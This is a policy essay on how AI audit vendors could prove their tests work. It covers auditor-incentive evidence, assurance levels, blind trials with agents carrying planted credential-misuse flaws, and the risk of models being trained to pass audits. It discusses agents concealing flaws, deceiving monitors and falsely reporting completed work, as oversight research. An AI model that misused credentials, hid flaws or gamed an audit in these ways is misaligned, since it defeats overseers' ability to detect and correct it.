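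The insurance business could do more for validity than its founders' argument suggests. An insurer has to record which clients made claims, how much each claim cost and how long each policy ran. AIUC could compare these records with its earlier test scores to see whether agents that scored badly later caused more losses. This would test predictive validity, though it would need many claims. It would persuade outsiders only if they could check the data. Publishers of integrity tests lost trust because they controlled the evidence on their own products.

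For now, Zeltser advises buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested the agent's controls. They should check which model version and tools the audit covered, and ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires many factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and followed them for two years. The 240 factories in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors.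 For the other 233, the economists changed the rules:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

In the control group, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements showed that the true share was 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by honest error.

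By these figures, 59 out of 100 factories broke the limit and the auditors flagged 7. Even if all 7 were over the limit, the audit's sensitivity was only 12 percent. The other 93 passed, and at least 52 of them, or 56 percent, were over the limit. Without the audit, a regulator would have put the chance that a factory was over the limit at 59 percent, so a pass lowered that estimate by at most about 3 percentage points.

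Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a factory. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reductions coming from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked for factories under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. These auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution, so incompetence cannot explain the false reports.

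The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. The repeated measurements might have kept auditors honest even if the factories had continued to pay them. The results support making all the changes together. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

Bond ratings provide non-randomized evidence on the effect of who pays, taken alone. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared how the rating agencies Moody's and S&P rated the same bonds in the early 1970s, when Moody's charged the companies that issued them and S&P still charged investors. Moody's gave higher ratings. In 1974 S&P began to charge the companies too, and its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Higher ratings are not necessarily wrong, and S&P may have changed in other ways, but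 the timing is what one would expect if agencies favor whoever pays them.

An AI auditor who wanted to please a client could usually do so without inventing results, by choosing easier scenarios, a narrower scope or a more lenient threshold. Each choice could be defensible on its own, which makes bias harder to detect than in Gujarat, where an engineer could repeat a measurement at the same chimney. However, a second team can repeat an entire AI audit on an identical copy of the system, using scenarios it chooses itself.

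Gujarat's auditors had working instruments but misreported the readings, so the reforms there only had to fix the reporting. AI audits have that problem too, but their tests are also not sensitive enough. Changing how AI auditors are paid would make their reports more truthful, but it would not make the tests more sensitive.

Instead of hiring their own auditors, developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign auditors from an approved list. The main obstacle is probably the shortage of qualified evaluators, because random assignment makes little difference if the list has only three names. Developers would also object to giving unreleased models to a firm they had not chosen. Taxpayers, rather than developers, fund government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, but where these bodies have no legal right of access, they still depend on developers to grant it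 voluntarily.

### What audit firms want

Several audit firms have asked for stricter rules, and they stand to gain from them. Desai, whose firm Schellman was the first that AIUC authorized, calls for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of audit quality. Desai also wants evaluators to be free to report unfavorable findings when a developer disputes them, and wants standards that smaller developers can afford. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would protect the public and keep auditors who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't".

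These requests are sensible, and the concern about cheap competitors is justified because fast, template-based SOC 2 reports have caused trouble. An established firm could also meet most of the requests fairly easily, since it already has accredited staff and a quality review. Desai asks assessors to explain their methods but not to publish how often those methods detect a planted problem, a figure that could embarrass a well-known firm as easily as a new one.

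## What evidence should an audit vendor have to show?

A rule requiring audit vendors to prove their tests work could borrow most of its content from four existing documents. Two are proposals for AI audits, one covers psychological tests, and one covers medical tests. None sets a minimum detection rate.

### Four models for a standard

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit of a frontier AI company:

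| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and some internal information | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the models' internals, internal documents, and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
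| 3, high | Years | Full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Checks on the hardware, and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The January 2026 paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. Independence rules tighten as the levels rise, and from level 3 someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor.

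A stated level helps readers interpret a clean report. At level 1, they know the auditor largely took the company's word for whatever it could not test. But the levels describe access and effort, which don't guarantee detection. In *AuditBench*, a tool that altered the model's internal activity did worse than ordinary conversation. One vendor's level 2 audits could catch 90 percent of flawed systems and another's only 20 percent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make sure their evaluations measure what they claim to measure, but no level requires a measured detection rate.

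Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three kinds of independence: who appoints and pays the auditor, how many components the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system, and how hard it would be to tamper with the records. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Even if a regulator appointed the auditor, the audit would get 0 if the auditor used the audited company's model to read logs that the audited system wrote about itself.

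Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol also requires auditors to report sensitivity and specificity "together or not at all." But this applies only if someone has measured the auditor's performance, so a vendor that never runs a trial has nothing to report. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a high grade on a badly designed audit would mean only "well-attested irrelevance."

One cited example of such a measurement comes from a verification software company, though its tool is simpler and does not audit AI agents. The company ran 2,940 evaluations of the tool, covering 60 cases and four kinds of fault. The tool raised no false alarms on 60 clean cases, which supports a false positive rate of at most 5 percent. The company ran the study itself, but outsiders can repeat a sample of the checks.

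The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies, calls the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect, because evidence can only support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. Several of its rules would suit AI audits. If buyers are likely to read too much into a score, the test's developer must warn them. Anyone who recommends a test for its indirect benefits, such as making people more careful, needs evidence of those benefits, and anyone who claims that coaching has little effect on scores must document how much effect it has.

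AERA's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* sets no accuracy threshold. It leaves the amount of evidence to professional judgment, though higher stakes call for more. It also makes test users responsible for judging whether the evidence fits their situation. Relying on users' judgment works less well when the user is a developer who wants a favorable audit.

Medicine offers the closest precedent, because medical researchers routinely compare a test's results with an independent finding of who has the disease. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test's accuracy should report. These include how the researchers established who had the disease, whether they chose the cutoff before seeing the results, whether the people reading the test already knew the diagnosis, what happened to inconclusive results, and who paid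 for the study. The list also includes the full table comparing test results with the independent findings, which many studies of integrity tests left out. But STARD covers only reporting and sets no minimum accuracy, so a study of a worthless test could satisfy all 30 items.

### Seven requirements

A vendor should have to show seven things before it tells the public that a system passed. These requirements come from combining these documents with the record of the polygraph and the integrity test.

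An audit vendor should first have to show a precise claim, written before testing, that states what behavior counts as the problem, how often it must occur, and which results lead to a pass. Brundage and colleagues recommend this practice, called pre-registration, which is common in the sciences. It would prevent the kind of shifting definition that let the Energy Department's polygraph examiners count every failed test as a success. The vendor should also name the conclusions that readers might wrongly draw, such as that an agent is honest because it never misused a credential.

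The vendor should then show that its verdicts are repeatable by having a second team, which doesn't know the first team's verdicts, audit the same systems with new runs. Without this check, a certificate could depend on which employees did the work or on a lucky set of runs. The test should include both flawed and sound systems, because two teams that clear every system will agree even if neither can detect flaws.

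Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong, so the vendor also needs a detection rate and a false positive rate from blind trials with planted problems. The trials must include enough different flaws to support the rate the vendor advertises. They should also include sound agents that are easy to mistake for flawed ones, such as an agent that often mentions its colleagues' credentials but never uses them. Bossuyt and colleagues warn of a similar problem in medicine, where comparing patients only with healthy people may not show how a test performs in a clinic.

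Someone the vendor does not pay should build the flawed systems used to test the audit, hold the answer key and do the scoring. Researchers never settled why publishers' own studies of integrity tests gave better results than studies by other researchers. AI audit vendors and their critics could avoid a similar dispute if trials are independent from the start.

The evidence also has to match the intended use. Buros, which reviews published psychological tests, expects the publisher to state what the scores are for and which people the test suits, and to justify both. Similarly, Bossuyt and colleagues note that the sensitivity and specificity of medical tests vary from one setting to another. This requirement would stop a vendor from validating its audit on short conversations and then certifying an agent that works alone for a day. To make a claim about behavior with customers, the vendor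 needs to compare its results with records of actual use, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4.

The vendor should disclose what the audit covered, what it left out and why, and any unfavorable results. Those results include failed audits of the same system, planted flaws the vendor missed, and errors in the vendor's software. Disclosing failed audits would prevent a developer from commissioning three audits and publishing only the one it passed.

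Omissions can be hard to see even in authentic records. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the verification company had to exclude 82 of 3,413 web addresses from its records because its tool might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the tool stopped reading exactly at its size limit. Nobody had altered the records, but a reader who took them for complete pages would have been misled. An AI judge that read only the beginning of a long transcript would create the same problem.

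The certificate and the validation behind it should expire. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to say which changes would require a new review. They note that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to require one. The validation needs its own expiry date because a trial on last year's models may not show how well the audit works on newer ones.

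Audit methods could become outdated within months, and a standard that prescribes a technique could become obsolete with them. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, a review of reporting rules for medical AI, warns that AI advances may outpace the 2025 version of STARD for AI diagnostic tools. A standard that required vendors to measure their detection rate every six months would be less likely to become obsolete, because vendors could change techniques whenever they liked, as long as they repeated the trial.

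### A validation file for an invented vendor

Suppose a small firm called Larkfield audits coding agents for one problem, the unauthorized use of credentials. Its validation file might contain the following:

| Requirement | What Larkfield's file shows |
|---|---|
| Claim | An agent has the problem if some condition that could arise in ordinary software work makes it use an unauthorized credential at least half the time |
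| Test and pass mark | 400 different software sessions. The agent fails if it misuses a credential in two or more |
| Repeatability | A second team reached the same verdict on 18 of 20 agents, half of them flawed |
| Detection rate | The audit flagged 48 of 60 flawed agents |
| False positive rate | The audit flagged 3 of 60 sound agents |
| Independence | A university laboratory built the agents, kept the answers and scored the trial, with money from a public fund |
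| Intended use | The sessions came from four software companies. Nobody has compared the results with agents' behavior at work |
| Exclusions and unfavorable results | No sessions over two hours, and no groups of agents. An earlier version of the test flagged only 31 of the 60 flawed agents |
| Expiry | Larkfield must repeat the trial every six months |

The laboratory gave each of the 60 flawed agents a different trigger, so they count as 60 separate cases. For example, one agent misused credentials only after several failed attempts, and another only when a deadline was close. A score of 48 out of 60 is a detection rate of 80 percent and supports, with 95 percent confidence, a true rate of at least 70 percent. The 3 false alarms support a false positive rate of at most 12 percent.

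The laboratory also planted the flaws in three ways, with 20 agents for each. Larkfield caught 19 of the agents that had learned the behavior from documents, 16 of those that had learned it from demonstrations, and 13 of those whose original training had included it. The flaws in the last group are probably the most similar to natural ones. Catching 13 of 20 supports only the claim that Larkfield's detection rate for that group is at least 44 percent.

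Now suppose a developer hires Larkfield to audit an agent called Osprey 4.1, which fails. The developer retrains it, and Larkfield tests the new version, Osprey 4.2, on 400 new sessions and finds no misuse. The strongest sentence that the certificate may carry is then something like this:

> On November 20, 2026, after an earlier version failed, Osprey 4.2 used no unauthorized credential in 400 software sessions of up to two hours, with the instructions and tools listed in the report. In blind trials, this audit flagged 48 of 60 agents with a planted tendency to misuse credentials, including 13 of 20 in the hardest group. It also flagged 3 of 60 agents without that tendency. This result expires on February 20, 2027, or earlier if the model, instructions, tools or permissions change.

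In the certificate, Larkfield must not claim that Osprey "does not misuse credentials," because 12 of the 60 agents with that flaw passed the same test. Larkfield also must not call Osprey "safe" or "trustworthy," since it tested only one kind of behavior, or predict how Osprey will behave with customers until somebody has compared the test results with actual use.

A customer can use the detection rate to estimate how much a pass lowers the chance that an agent has the flaw. If one in five such agents has the flaw, a pass lowers the chance from 20 percent to 5 percent at the measured detection rate, but only to 13 percent if the true rate is 44 percent. The real chance may be higher in both cases, because an agent whose previous version failed is more likely than average to have the flaw.

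That sentence is too long for a badge, but Larkfield could use a shorter one, such as "No credential misuse found by a test that catches about 8 in 10 planted cases." A version without the detection rate would omit the figure readers most need.

### The cost to small vendors

Small vendors could reasonably complain that a trial with 120 agents is expensive. The cost depends mostly on how much of the audit requires human work. In Anthropic's trial, a researcher reviewed five models in two hours. At that pace, 120 agents would take 48 hours of review, plus computing. The UK AI Security Institute's blue team had 160 person-hours for five models. At that pace, 120 agents would take 3,840 person-hours, or about two years of work for one person.

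A vendor whose audits are mostly automated could therefore afford the trial, but one that relies on long expert investigations might not. That would be bad if the experts find things that automated audits miss. Such a vendor could still run a smaller trial and advertise the lower detection rate it supports. For example, detecting four out of four flawed agents would support a rate of at least 47 percent.

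Building the flawed agents is a separate expense that vendors can share. A laboratory can give every vendor copies of the same set, which would also make their results comparable. The laboratory would have to replace the agents from time to time, because vendors would eventually learn which ones were flawed.

### One minimum or several

A regulator could set one minimum detection rate for every audit, or require a higher rate where a missed flaw would do more harm. A single minimum is easier to understand and enforce, but it would probably be too strict for an agent that organizes files or too lenient for one that handles payments.

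The minimum detection rate should depend on how much risk people will accept after a pass. Suppose again that 20 percent of agents have the flaw and the audit clears 95 percent of sound ones. If a 10 percent chance of a flaw after a pass is acceptable, the audit needs to detect about 58 percent of flawed agents. If only a 1 percent chance is acceptable, it needs to detect about 96 percent. A vendor could demonstrate the lower rate with a perfect score on 6 flawed agents, but the higher rate would require a perfect score on more than 70. Matching the minimum to the stakes would therefore spare vendors of low-risk audits most of the expense.

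However, nobody knows how common most flaws are, so a regulator would have to guess the 20 percent figure. Developers would also argue that their products belong in the lowest category. AIUC-1 certificates already differ in what they cover. A certificate that states the measured rates would at least let customers see the difference.

Grades based on independence or access are less suitable as minimums. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose requiring a grade of at least 2 on each of their three scales for high-risk systems. In their mathematical model, an audit that just meets this minimum catches and reports 46 percent of faults of the kind it handles worst. An internal team with an unrelated AI model and well-protected records catches and reports 52 percent, but fails the minimum because it belongs to the audited company. These percentages come from assumed values rather than measurements, and Ghanem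 and Al-Bander treat their minimums as placeholders. The comparison still shows how a rule about the auditor's characteristics could exclude the better audit.

### Licenses, methods and uses

Regulators could license vendors, approve their methods, or limit what people may do with the results.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a form of licensing in which vendors earn a basic accreditation and can add others in specialties such as alignment and cybersecurity. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that the US created after the Enron scandal to oversee financial auditors, which could revoke a vendor's accreditation. One way to inspect a vendor would be to have another auditor repeat its work with the same access. Many contributors to the proposal work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI and would benefit from a larger audit market, but the new body would also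 constrain those organizations.

The Gujarat experiment showed that both the source of an auditor's pay and repeated measurements deserve attention. Licensing addresses dishonesty and incompetence, but it doesn't show that a test works. Polygraph examiners, for example, could be licensed without any record of accuracy. Buyers would also learn little from a general license about a vendor's particular strengths. At a 2024 workshop, an OpenAI manager complained that there was no clear framework for determining which outside evaluators were trustworthy "and in what areas," according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

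Validation should cover a vendor's staff as well as its software. In Anthropic's trial, a researcher caught saboteurs that the automated agent's overall report had missed. A firm that bought the same software could not claim the researcher's score. Each vendor would therefore need its own trial for each property it certifies.

Limits on how audit results are used could start immediately because they don't depend on any measurement. A regulator could forbid developers from treating a passed audit as sufficient reason to release a system or remove human approval. Such limits reduce the harm from a weak audit but don't improve the audit itself. They are also hard to enforce, since a developer can usually cite another reason for its decision.

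The three approaches address different failures, so a regulator has good reason to combine them. It could reasonably begin with limits on use and require validation as soon as trials become available. A law protecting auditors from lawsuits could encourage them to take part. Brundage and colleagues recommend such protection for auditors who follow best practices, and a current blind trial could be one of those practices.

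### Public methods and secret scenarios

Keeping scenarios secret, as Gray Swan does, protects a test from developers but makes the test harder for buyers to judge. AERA's *New Edition of Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing To Be Released*, a notice about the 2014 edition, describes a similar tension in psychological testing between publishers' proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate them.

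A vendor can publish most of its method without revealing its scenarios. It would publish its definition of the problem, how it samples scenarios, its scoring rules and its pass mark. It would keep the current scenarios secret from developers and buyers but let the independent laboratory inspect them. Once the vendor retired a set of scenarios, it would publish them so that anyone could check whether they had been realistic.

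A developer that runs the audited model on its own computers may be able to record the tests, so they may not stay secret. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding marked data to the tests so that auditors can later detect whether a model was trained on them. Secure computing environments could hide the tests from the developer altogether, but trials of one such system have so far involved only small models not in commercial use.

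The rule about coaching in AERA's standards suggests a way to test whether training on old scenarios helps flawed models pass an audit. The laboratory could take 20 flawed agents that the audit had caught, train copies of them to behave well in last year's published scenarios, and check that the copies still showed the flaw in other situations. The vendor would then audit the copies with its current scenarios. If it caught 19 of the 20, training on old scenarios would be a minor concern. If it caught only 8, the vendor would have to tell buyers that developers can train a model to pass. Keeping the current scenarios secret would then offer little protection, because developers could prepare for them by training on the old ones.

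### Disclosure alone, or no certificate without validation

The more lenient approach would let any vendor issue certificates as long as it disclosed what evidence it had, if any. A vendor with no evidence would have to write "detection rate not measured" on its certificates. Supporters of this approach can argue that nobody yet knows what minimum is reasonable, and that a regulator who sets one too early could exclude good methods. New vendors could enter the market and improve. Careful buyers could choose vendors with better evidence, which would give the others a reason to run trials.

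STARD's history gives some support to this view. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* reports that studies of medical tests were reported more completely after STARD appeared. But after the first version in 2003, the average study reported only 1.4 more of the listed items, according to Bossuyt and colleagues. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of emergency ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items, and that only five mentioned following STARD. Medical journals can also send back an incomplete paper, whereas an audit vendor decides for itself what to publish.

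Disclosure also helps only people who read and understand it. A purchasing department might notice the words "detection rate not measured," but the experiments with AI labels suggest that many ordinary users would notice only that the system was certified. People harmed by someone else's agent would have no reason to read the disclosure.

The stricter approach would withhold certificates until the vendor had validated its test. Li and colleagues use a version of this for benchmark audits. A result that has not met their conditions gets a label such as "scorer-unvalidated" instead of a verdict, so readers learn what is missing. Kim and colleagues require empirical evidence that an AI assurance method is effective, as one of their five requirements for such methods.

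Strict rules could leave nobody able to issue certificates. No result could have met all the conditions that Li and colleagues themselves set. Brundage and colleagues warn that asking the impossible encourages auditors to cut corners. BBBOnLine, the stricter privacy certifier, eventually stopped taking new applicants. If nobody issued certificates, some developers would stop paying for audits, and faults that even a mediocre audit would have found might reach customers.

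A regulator can reduce this risk by letting unvalidated vendors audit systems and report what they find, but not certify that a system has passed. A vendor with no validation can still prove that it found a fault by showing the transcript, and others can try to reproduce the behavior. But the value of a clean result depends entirely on how often the test would have found a fault if one existed. The White House accord allows this approach because it requires companies to hire an auditor, not to obtain a certificate.

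Some developers want the certificate more than the findings, and they would probably buy fewer audits under this rule. Nobody can estimate the size of that loss. The rule would also give vendors a strong reason to run a blind trial quickly, which disclosure alone has not done. A notice period of perhaps a year would let laboratories build enough flawed systems for these trials before the rule took effect.

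The wait would be much longer for deceptive intent, because researchers cannot yet plant it reliably. Until they can, no vendor could certify under the stricter approach that a system is free of it. A vendor could still certify its findings on particular deceptive acts, such as false reports of completed work.
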